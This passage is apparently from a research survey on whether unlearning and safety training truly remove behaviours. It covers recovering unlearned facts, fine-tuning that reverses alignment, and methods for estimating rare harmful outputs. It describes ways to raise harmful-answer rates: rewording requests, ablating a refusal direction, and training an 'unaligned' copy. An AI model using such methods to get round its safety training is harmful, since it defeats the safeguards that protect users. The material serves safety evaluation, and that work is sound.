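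In their experiments, the result also depended heavily on the test. RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal representations of the target, reduced Qwen3-VL's accuracy at identifying things in pictures from 88.8% to 2.5% on one set of multiple-choice questions. When the questions gave the name instead of a picture, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%, so RMU had removed the model's ability to recognise the targets but little of its other knowledge about them.

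### Recovering unlearned facts

The biographies, true/false questions and names all revealed surviving knowledge without further training. Small changes to a prompt can do the same. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by emphasising the relevant keywords in the question. It found that unlearning methods that avoided this problem tended to severely damage the model's other knowledge.

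In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used a stricter test for erasure. After unlearning a set of facts, they retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the others. If the facts are independent, retraining on some can't teach the model the others, so any that return must still have been in the weights. They tried unlearning by gradient ascent, RMU and training on incorrect facts. For facts learned in pretraining, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy whenever unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

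Deeb and Roger's overall recovery figure of 88% doesn't separate frequent facts from infrequent ones, but it limits how much frequency could have mattered. If both halves of the facts started with the same accuracy and the more frequent half recovered completely, the less frequent half must have recovered 76%. Frequency may therefore greatly affect how thoroughly these methods suppress a fact, but the methods must also have failed to erase some of the less frequent facts.

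## How easily further training undoes alignment

Retraining a model on some of the facts it was trained to forget can bring back others, and further training can similarly undo a model's alignment. Alignment here means training that makes a model follow its developers' wishes, for example by refusing harmful requests. One explanation is that fine-tuned models drift back towards what their base models were likely to do. In this section, prior likelihood means how often the base model shows a behaviour, and ease of reversal means how little further training it takes to bring that behaviour back after alignment. Reversal often takes much less training than alignment did. There is much less evidence that prior likelihood determines which behaviours return, because most experiments varied only the amount of training.

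### Prediction as compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity, and explain it by treating a language model as a program that compresses text. An efficient code gives common texts short descriptions and rare texts long ones. If a model gives a text probability P, the ideal code for that text takes about

−log₂ P bits,

so a text with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Learning to predict text and learning to compress it are therefore the same task.

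A model that compresses a large dataset and a small one saves the most space by fitting its code to the large one. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment, so Ji and colleagues expect pretraining to constrain the model much more strongly. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiffer spring less. If pretraining used a million times as much data, a disturbance that moved the model one unit away from the alignment data would move it only a millionth of a unit away from the pretraining data.

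They expect two effects. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound is the tendency of a more strongly aligned model to return to that distribution faster when its alignment training is reversed.

### The elasticity theorem

The theorem concerns a model trained on pretraining data, alignment data and a small amount of further data, all pooled together. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by that of the alignment data, and l the size of the further data divided by that of the alignment data. The theorem assumes that k is very large and l very small. Let g₁ and g₂ be the model's normalised compression rates on the pretraining and alignment data. Each is a constant minus the code length per token. Then

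dg₂/dl = Θ(k × dg₁/dl), with both derivatives positive.

Ji and colleagues conclude that, up to a constant factor, further fine-tuning harms performance on the alignment data k times as much as performance on the pretraining data.

The proof represents each dataset as a tree of possible answers, cut off at the depth the model can store. It assumes that the datasets are independent and that the answer probabilities follow Pareto distributions with the same parameters, so a few answers are common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main theoretical limitation.

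The signs are a bigger problem. By the paper's definition, a higher g means shorter codes, so two positive derivatives would mean that further data improves compression of both datasets. The proof also drops a term as large as the one it keeps. Differentiating the paper's formula without that approximation gives, at l = 0,

k × dg₁/dl + dg₂/dl = 0.

The derivatives therefore can't both be positive. When k is large, dg₁/dl is negative and dg₂/dl is positive, so a little unrelated data makes the model slightly worse on the pretraining data and better on the alignment data. The model improves on the alignment data because the unrelated data dilutes pretraining habits that were hurting its predictions there. The factor of k still holds, but it doesn't support the conclusion that alignment suffers.

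Pooling the data also ignores the order of training, and real fine-tuning doesn't revisit the pretraining data. The theorem has no term for the base model's probability of any particular behaviour, so even a corrected version would link fragility to the amount of data, not to prior likelihood.

### Comparing forward and reverse training

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on general instructions (Alpaca), on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and on answers from conversations labelled safe (BeaverTails). They split each dataset into three equal parts and saved the model after each part. They then trained the saved models on one another's answers to new prompts. Forward training moved an earlier model towards a later one, and reverse training did the opposite. The table gives the losses for the first and last saved models, with reverse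 training first in each pair.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.1666, 0.2346 | 0.1835, 0.2345 | 0.2341, 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.2011, 0.2542 | 0.1825, 0.2429 | 0.2393, 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails | 0.2845, 0.2883 | 0.2464, 0.2606 | 0.2277, 0.2709 |

Reverse training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, including those between neighbouring models. The median gap was 0.016, and the smallest was 0.0002.

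The results are impressively consistent, but the losses may not measure resistance. Some texts are easier for any model to predict. If the earlier models wrote more formulaic answers, reverse training would have a lower loss even without any tendency to return to the base model. Subtracting the entropy of the target answers, which is the unavoidable part of each loss, would remove this problem. All the saved models had also received some fine-tuning, so the comparison never returned a model to its state before fine-tuning.

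### Rebound, model size and pretraining data

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on two tasks. In one, the models continued the openings of IMDb film reviews, and a classifier measured the share of positive continuations. In the other, the models answered BeaverTails prompts, and a separate model scored the safety of their answers. The researchers first trained the models on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive or safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative or unsafe ones.

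Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first, which Ji and colleagues attribute to rebound, and then levelled off, which they attribute to resistance near the pretrained distribution.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with versions of TinyLlama saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining. With more parameters or more pretraining, the initial fall was steeper and the later one slower. Versions saved after 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens showed the same trend on film reviews. They also found rebound in a 72-billion-parameter model and when they used DPO for the reversal.

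These trends could instead arise because larger and longer-trained models learn more from each example. More pretraining on the same mixture of text doesn't necessarily make negative reviews or unsafe answers more likely, so the TinyLlama results suggest that something other than prior likelihood affects the speed of reversal.

None of these experiments deliberately varied how likely the base model was to show the behaviour. The closest is a version that trained the model on negative reviews and then positive ones, which also produced rebound. A tendency to return to the base model's behaviour could explain this, but so could any mechanism that makes recent fine-tuning easy to reverse.

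### Other reasons for a fast return

In the earlier two-answer model, reversal is fast even without any pull from pretraining. Fine-tuning on wanted answers takes 103 units of training to lower an unwanted answer from 50% to 1%, but fine-tuning on unwanted answers returns it to 50% in 5.6. Lowering it further, to 0.1%, takes 1,005 units in total, but reversing that takes only 7.9, so nearly ten times as much alignment training adds little protection.

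This doesn't explain why the models with the most positive training ended up with the worst scores. Perhaps they also learned from the positive reviews how to write film reviews in general, so training on the negative reviews only had to change the sentiment.

Alignment may also be shallow, changing little beyond the start of an answer. Suppose a base model begins to comply with 90% of harmful requests, and 80% of those answers turn out harmful. If alignment lowers only the first figure, to 1%, the rate of harmful answers falls from 72% to 0.8%. Further training then has to restore only the opening, because a harmful continuation is still 80% likely once the model starts to comply. The useful measure here is therefore the probability of a harmful continuation given a compliant opening. Ji and colleagues measured whole answers, so their results can't distinguish shallow changes from elasticity.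 Shallow changes probably can't explain the film-review results, though, since sentiment runs through the whole text.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound effect from the training step itself. In their simplest case, where the model writes a single token, a step of size η changes the probability S of an aligned answer by

η × S(1 − S) × [D − S × C₊ + (1 − S) × C₋].

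D measures how much more the training data resembles the model's aligned answers than its unaligned ones. C₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the aligned answers, given that the answer is aligned, and C₋ is the same for unaligned answers. The terms containing C₊ and C₋ are the rebound, and they depend only on the model's current distribution, not on what it learned in pretraining.

The formula predicts that narrow alignment is more fragile. In this example, S is 90%, C₋ is 0.1, and each refusal sentence is treated as a single token. If the model always refuses with the same sentence, C₊ is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If it uses ten sentences equally often, C₊ is 0.1 and the rebound is −0.08.

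Huang and colleagues tested this by training models on four kinds of safe answers, from a single refusal sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles, and then training them further on unsafe answers. Among models with equal safety rates, those trained on less varied answers lost their safety faster, so the likelihood of unsafe answers didn't fully determine how easily the safety training could be undone. These models also lost their safety faster when the further training used the Alpaca dataset instead of unsafe answers. But all the models had trained on Alpaca before the experiment, so this result may partly reflect their earlier exposure to it.

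Huang and colleagues repeated the rebound experiments more directly, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B with 8,192 examples in each stage. Scores quickly returned to their starting level, regardless of how long the first stage had lasted. Models trained to give harmful advice also stopped doing so after a few steps of training on good advice, so fast reversal is not specific to good behaviour.

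Reverse training restored the models' old behaviour but not their old distribution. Huang and colleagues stopped the reverse training when the rate of safe answers was within half a percentage point of its starting value, then trained on the original safe answers again. Models with a longer first stage of training relearned faster. In one run with Gemma, the safe answers had a perplexity of 4.0 in the base model. When reverse training stopped, their perplexity was 3.2 in the model with a first stage of 128 steps and 2.8 in the model with one of 1,024. Models with the same safety rate therefore differed in both perplexity and relearning speed, although the length of the first stage may have caused both differences.

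### Which examples wear alignment down

Harmless training data can also weaken alignment. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) investigated which examples weaken it most. They suspected those with large gradients, because these would change the aligned model most. They used three methods to select 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each selection. In the table, attack success is the share of 520 harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, and KL divergence measures the distance from the pretrained model.

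| Examples chosen | Attack success, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | KL divergence, Qwen | KL divergence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Before fine-tuning, attack success was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. Fine-tuning on examples with large gradients damaged alignment the most and left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. Even after this training, Llama was much closer to its aligned version (a divergence of 0.14) than to its pretrained one.

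Bach and colleagues also checked whether large gradients pointed from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones. In some parts of the final layer, large gradients pointed that way slightly more than medium ones did, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 between a gradient's size and its direction. They found no such effect in the middle layers.

The large-gradient examples shared a more obvious feature, short answers. These averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the medium group, and many were classifications or brief factual answers. Their average loss of 5.23 per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 187, against about 10 for the medium group. The aligned model tended to write at length, so training on these examples forced it to change its format, which may have made it less safe as a side effect.

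Limiting the size of the gradients helped much less than choosing examples with medium-sized gradients. Over a sequence of four tasks, attack success on Qwen averaged 36.7% with ordinary training, 31.2% with limited gradients and 10.2% with medium-gradient examples. Bach and colleagues conclude that the choice of examples matters, not only the size of the updates. But their optimiser, AdamW, already rescales updates according to recent gradients, so the limit may have had little effect on the updates.

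The study shows that answers unlikely under the aligned model tend to do more damage. Elasticity predicts more specifically that the most damaging answers are those much more likely under the base model than under the aligned model. Comparing each answer's probability under the two models would test this.

### Changing what the base model is likely to do

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the prior by changing only the text about AI in the pretraining data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and gave them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The base model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic stories and articles about misbehaving AI to the unfiltered data raised it to 51%, while adding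 similar texts about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system message asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose earlier training included examples of well-behaved AI. The model whose earlier training included extra stories about misbehaving AI ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. The removal hypothesis predicts the opposite order, but these two models had started only six percentage points apart, and Tice and colleagues trained each model only once.

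The timing of the added text mattered more than the elasticity theorem would suggest. Adding 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI at the end of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as much was spread throughout training.

Tice and colleagues also looked for rebound by fine-tuning the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python tasks. Misalignment rates changed little and did not return to base-model levels. This counts against the idea that any further training moves a model back towards its original behaviour. However, the multiple-choice questions had already been used in the models' training, and the earlier fine-tuning had changed some of the rates only slightly, leaving little to reverse.

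Tice and colleagues most directly tested whether base-model likelihood predicts reversal by fine-tuning all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Such narrow training can cause bad behaviour in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. All four models showed this effect, and no kind of pretraining gave consistent protection, even though the base rates had ranged from 9% to 51%. But Tice and colleagues measured behaviour after a fixed amount of training, so they could have missed differences in how quickly it changed. The base rates also came from dilemmas about AI, so they may be a poor measure of how readily a model gives reckless advice.

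Filtering has worked much better against dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models pretrained on filtered data resisted attempts to restore their knowledge of biological threats for up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps and 300 million tokens. They were the most resistant models in all but one comparison. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it weakened two other safeguards.

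The difference is probably due to the gap between teaching and elicitation that *Bits That Count* measured. A model that never learned a set of facts has to be taught them. Tice and colleagues' filtered model was trained on little text about misbehaving AI, but it could already write about medicine, money and sport, so fine-tuning only had to change which advice it gave.

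## Measuring how often a rare output occurs

Tice and colleagues' base models chose misaligned options often enough for the researchers to measure the rates by counting. After safety training, many harmful answers are far too rare for that, so testing either hypothesis on them requires first estimating how likely they are. In most of this section, prior likelihood means the elicitation probability for one fixed query, and effort means the number of samples. Researchers can now estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from a few hundred samples, and in small models they have estimated the probabilities of artificial events as rare as one in a billion. But a harmless rewording of the query can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

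### Asking the same question 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on 313 plainly harmful, undisguised requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. Each model answered each request once at temperature zero and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small language model trained as a judge scored every answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

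| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B failed on only one request at temperature zero but eventually failed on 56 with repeated sampling. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

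The number of requests with at least one harmful answer among 10,000 is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model always refused. The Olmo result suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, because a false-alarm rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have produced a figure higher than 17.9%. If the rate is no higher for the other models, at least 68% of the requests drew a genuinely harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. But the rate may differ between models, because they refuse in different styles and the judge may misclassify some styles more often than others.

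### Sampling from an altered model

This experiment used over three million answers per model but gives only a rough estimate for most rare failures. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁴ with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million direct samples for a single query.

Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives to an answer x, q(x) the probability that the altered model gives to it, and h(x) a function that is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability we want is

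sum of p(x) h(x) = sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x),

where both sums run over all possible answers. The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the altered model, in which each harmful answer counts for its weight, p(x)/q(x), instead of 1. With k draws, the estimate is therefore the total weight of the harmful answers divided by k. It is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

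Suppose the altered model fails 10% of the time and is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce each failure, so each failure has a weight of 0.001. Then 500 draws from the altered model contain about 50 failures, and the estimate of the original model's failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 10⁻⁴. On average, 500 draws from the original would contain 0.05 failures. The standard error is about 13% of the estimate, and matching that precision would take about 550,000 draws from the original.

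That is a saving of over 1,000 times, but Angell and colleagues report savings of 10 to 20 times. Unequal weights are the likely reason for most of the gap. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error of the estimate into two parts:

(1/k) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ].

Here r is the altered model's failure rate, and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. The first part is large if failures are still rare, and the second is large if the weights are uneven. In the example all the weights were equal, so D was zero. If a tenth of the failures had a weight of 0.0091 and the rest had 0.0001, the average weight would still be 0.001, but D would be 7.3 and the standard error would triple to about 40%.

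Uneven weights are hard to avoid in long answers because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. A ratio of 1.05 on each of 200 tokens multiplies to about 17,000. Angell and colleagues therefore try to keep the altered model close to the original. They find a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it, which makes the model refuse less. They then have two ways of limiting the change:

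- They mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's. If each supplies half, no token can multiply the weight by more than 2.
- They let the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest, so only the opening affects the weight. This should work especially well if safety training mainly changed how answers begin.

They choose the strength of each adjustment using 10% of the requests, then apply the same settings to all of them.

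With 1,000 draws per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct draws. The agreement is less informative for the rarest failures, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the direct draws contained no failure. The direct estimates are also noisy. Ten failures in 10,000 draws are compatible with any true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 draws contain one failure on average, so the standard error is as large as the probability itself. Angell and colleagues say that 500 draws are enough at this level, which is probably true if only the order of magnitude matters.

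Besides refusals, the researchers estimated how often two of the models would flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two. But the tester always needs the model's weights, and reweighting can't correct for a judge that mislabels answers.

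### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues then asked another model, Grok-3, to paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without asking for wordings that would get past safety training. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests related to biological threats, which left 309. The table gives the estimated probability of a harmful answer for two requests picked at random, in the original wording and in the paraphrase with the highest estimate.

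| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Highest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, rewording the second request raised the probability from about one in 8 million to more than one in four.

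The smallest estimates are unreliable. Checking an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² directly would take hundreds of billions of samples, and the estimate will usually be too low if the altered model rarely fails in the way the original does. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates also exaggerates the figures in the other column. However, direct sampling confirmed the effect. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

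Some paraphrases also changed the request slightly. In one printed example, the original contains two questions and the paraphrase omits the second. These differences may account for part of the shift, but they seem unlikely to explain a millionfold change.

An elicitation probability measured on one query is therefore a poor description of the behaviour in general. Under the original wordings, Llama-3.1-8B was almost equally unlikely to comply with the two requests in the table. Trying 25 rewordings of each raised one probability to 0.14% and the other to 28%, a 200-fold difference. Phi-4 fits the elicitation hypothesis better, because the request it was more likely to comply with at first was still the more likely one after rewording, but the ratio between the two probabilities fell from about 190,000 to about 130. Two requests are too few to establish a pattern, and a direct test would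 correlate the original probability with the highest one across all 309 requests.

Averaging over wordings gives a more useful number, but a single wording can account for most of it. If the other 24 rewordings of the xenophobia request were as safe as the original, and users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, Llama's average failure probability would be about 1.1%, or 80,000 times the figure for the original.

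Testers should therefore spread their samples. In the same example, 10,000 samples of the original wording would have about a 0.1% chance of containing a harmful answer, while ten samples of each wording, 260 in total, would have a 96% chance. (Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to predict the worst failure rate among queries they haven't tested, which is a separate problem.)

### Random inputs instead of random answers

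If wording matters so much, one could fix the output and measure how often random inputs produce it. Wu and Hilton had already studied this at temperature zero in small transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight sources of random input, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and drew each token independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs from each source through each model. They then chose output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 model runs, too few for direct sampling to be useful.

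They tried importance sampling with two altered distributions of inputs. One changed the probability of each input token separately, favouring tokens that raised the target's score. They sampled from the other by repeatedly replacing one token of an input, guided by the same kind of gradient as GCG, the prompt search that Bhargava and colleagues used.

The other approach, extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that produces the target output. The simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the target would score highest. A more complex version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activations on about 65,000 inputs and splits each into two parts. If the parts are independent, any first part can be combined with any second part, which turns 65,000 real activations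 into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − log(p/q) − 1,

which is zero if the estimate is exact. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The table shows the average scores, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
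|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, step by step | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but not very well. Its score of 1.48 is what a single estimate would get if it were about four times too low or 11 times too high. When the search found no input that produced the target, the estimate was zero and the score would have been infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A tester facing a real rare failure couldn't make this adjustment, because they wouldn't know any true probabilities.

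Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid the adjustment by using a score that stays finite at zero. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is based on

the integral from p to q of (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where ε is a tiny constant and α sets the relative penalty for estimates that are too low. At α = 2 the formula is almost the same as Wu and Hilton's. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high are penalised about equally.

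They also introduce an estimator that works on activations through multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of commoner ones. If s is the target token's score minus the highest competing score, the target wins when s is above zero, and

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ the last level).

The method starts with a population of artificial activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, and copies the survivors. It then moves the copies at random, without letting any end up further from the target than the current cutoff, and repeats the process with a stricter cutoff. If each step has a probability of 10%, nine steps reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

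The best method depended on the penalty. At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. In a safety test, overestimating is usually less dangerous than underestimating, but QLD overestimated most for the rarest outputs, where this could cause the most false alarms. Importance sampling often returned zero for these outputs.

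Multilevel splitting's errors varied more from token to token than QLD's, and some of the activations it samples may not correspond to any possible text. The true probabilities are also uncertain, because an output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu tested only Wu and Hilton's small models and don't offer their estimates as safety guarantees.

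Extrapolation is still interesting because a search for an input that produces the rare output can fail completely. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash function's output as random. A search can miss a hidden trigger in the same way. Extrapolation might also miss it, because ordinary inputs may reveal little about the activations that a trigger causes.

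### Reaching one in a billion

Yang and colleagues return to random answers to a fixed prompt, but make the altered model by training a copy of the original. At each step they sample answers from the copy and train it to make the event more likely, while penalising the copy for moving away from the original's token probabilities. They strengthen the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. This method, iterative unalignment, needs no examples of the event, whereas Angell and colleagues need some failures to choose their settings.

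They mainly tested whether a chosen token would appear anywhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. They chose this event because its true probability is easy to calculate accurately. The original model gives every token a probability at each position, so even answers without the token contain information about how likely it was.

Estimating probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ to within a factor of ten 95% of the time took about 1,100 samples for events in 50-token answers from GPT-2 Small. Direct sampling would have needed 92 million. Training the copy used another 38,400 samples, but the method still used about 950 times less computation in total than direct sampling. Across 60 events with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 samples after training were typically within a factor of 15, 95% of the time. Errors were larger for the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

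Training isn't worthwhile for more common events. In one test, three given words had to appear in a set order. When the probability of this was 0.26%, iterative unalignment used about 60 times as much compute as direct sampling. The two methods used the same amount at a probability somewhere between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, and at about 10⁻⁶ iterative unalignment used 35 times less. When the words could appear in any order, the savings were smaller because the trained copy had to learn more ways of producing the event.

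An altered model can also miss some of the ways an event can happen. Suppose an event has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and happens equally often by two routes. The altered model takes the first route 20% of the time and the second once in a million samples. A run of 128 samples will almost always contain only the first route, so the estimate will be close to 5 × 10⁻⁹, half the true value, and the weights will look even, giving no sign of the error. About once in 8,000 runs, the second route will appear and make the estimate thousands of times too high. The method is therefore correct on average, but almost every run gives an underestimate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't prove that the altered model covers every route.

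They also need a score to guide the training. This is easy to construct when the event is a known token appearing, but harder for harmful advice or a destructive plan. The researchers suggest scoring a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, and using the event's exact definition to determine which samples count. Their events included swearing, as rated by a simple word-counting classifier, but no realistic assistant failures.

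### Splitting answers before they finish

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a rare output occurs without altering the model. They start many answers, pause them at intervals, and make more copies of the partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the total weight is unchanged.

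For example, suppose there are 1,000 partial answers with a weight of 0.001 each, and ten look dangerous. Those ten have a combined weight of 0.01. The method replaces them with 500 copies weighted 0.00002 each, and cuts the other 990 to 500. If five of the copies end in a harmful answer and nothing else does, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002 = 10⁻⁴. The original model writes every token, and the estimate is correct on average however the partial answers are grouped.

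Grouping does affect the accuracy of a single run. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a 33-million-parameter model would continue a children's story in a toxic way, which has a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Grouping first by the model's internal activations and later by the toxicity score was as accurate as direct sampling with about twice as many samples. Using the toxicity score throughout was only as accurate as direct sampling with 0.38 times as many, probably because the first few words of a story seldom show whether it will turn toxic. With random grouping, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero. Even the best version's estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ around an average of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

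The table compares the estimators.

| Method | What varies | What the tester needs | Probabilities tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues, steering | Answers | Weights and some harmful answers | Checked down to about 10⁻⁴ | Uneven weights |
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Inputs | Weights and the probability of each input | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | Often returns zero |
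| Wu and Hilton, QLD | Inputs | Activations | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | Overestimates the rarest outputs |
| Parulekar and Liu, multilevel splitting | Inputs | Activations and a fitted distribution | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | Errors vary between tokens |
| Yang and colleagues, trained copy | Answers | Weights and a score to train on | Down to 10⁻⁹ | Training cost and missed routes |
| Liu and colleagues, splitting answers | Answers | A score, and activations for the best results | About 10⁻⁵ and above | Small savings |

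Liu and colleagues compared their method with Angell and colleagues' on the toxic story. With the same number of samples, importance sampling from a steered model had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is worse than the roughly 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ that direct sampling would have had. But direct sampling would have returned zero in about 84% of runs, compared with 11% for steering and 3% for the best version of splitting. A tester with time for only one run would probably prefer steering or splitting to direct sampling.

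Their comparison on Llama-3.1-8B is less informative. For three harmful requests from StrongREJECT, they report average errors of 14% to 26% for splitting and 31% to 129% for steering, using 1,024 samples and five runs. But the steered model gave harmful answers 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of the time, compared with 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25% for the original. An altered model that fails about as rarely as the original has no advantage, so the comparison shows little about how a well-tuned one would perform. The original model's harmful answers to the first two requests were also common enough to measure directly. On those requests, splitting varied between runs at least as much as direct sampling would have, and it was clearly better only on the third.

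Splitting has a more convincing advantage when the definition of harm changes. On another story, Liu and colleagues collected samples for one toxicity threshold, then lowered it so that the event became nearly seven times as likely. When they reused the samples to estimate the new probability, steering underestimated it by 58%, while the versions of splitting that used activations were off by 1% to 2%. The steered model had produced mostly the most toxic stories, and too few of the milder ones that now counted. A developer who used steering and later broadened its definition of a harmful answer would have to build a new steered model and sample again.

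## Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

A developer also needs to know how a model will respond to queries that nobody has sent yet, which will far outnumber those in any test. In this section, prior likelihood means a behaviour's elicitation probabilities across a set of test queries, and effort means how many new queries someone must try before one is likely to elicit the behaviour. The highest probabilities in a small test can predict the highest in a set a hundred times larger, usually to within a factor of ten, if both sets of queries come from the same source. The forecast can be badly wrong if they don't.

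### What a clean test proves

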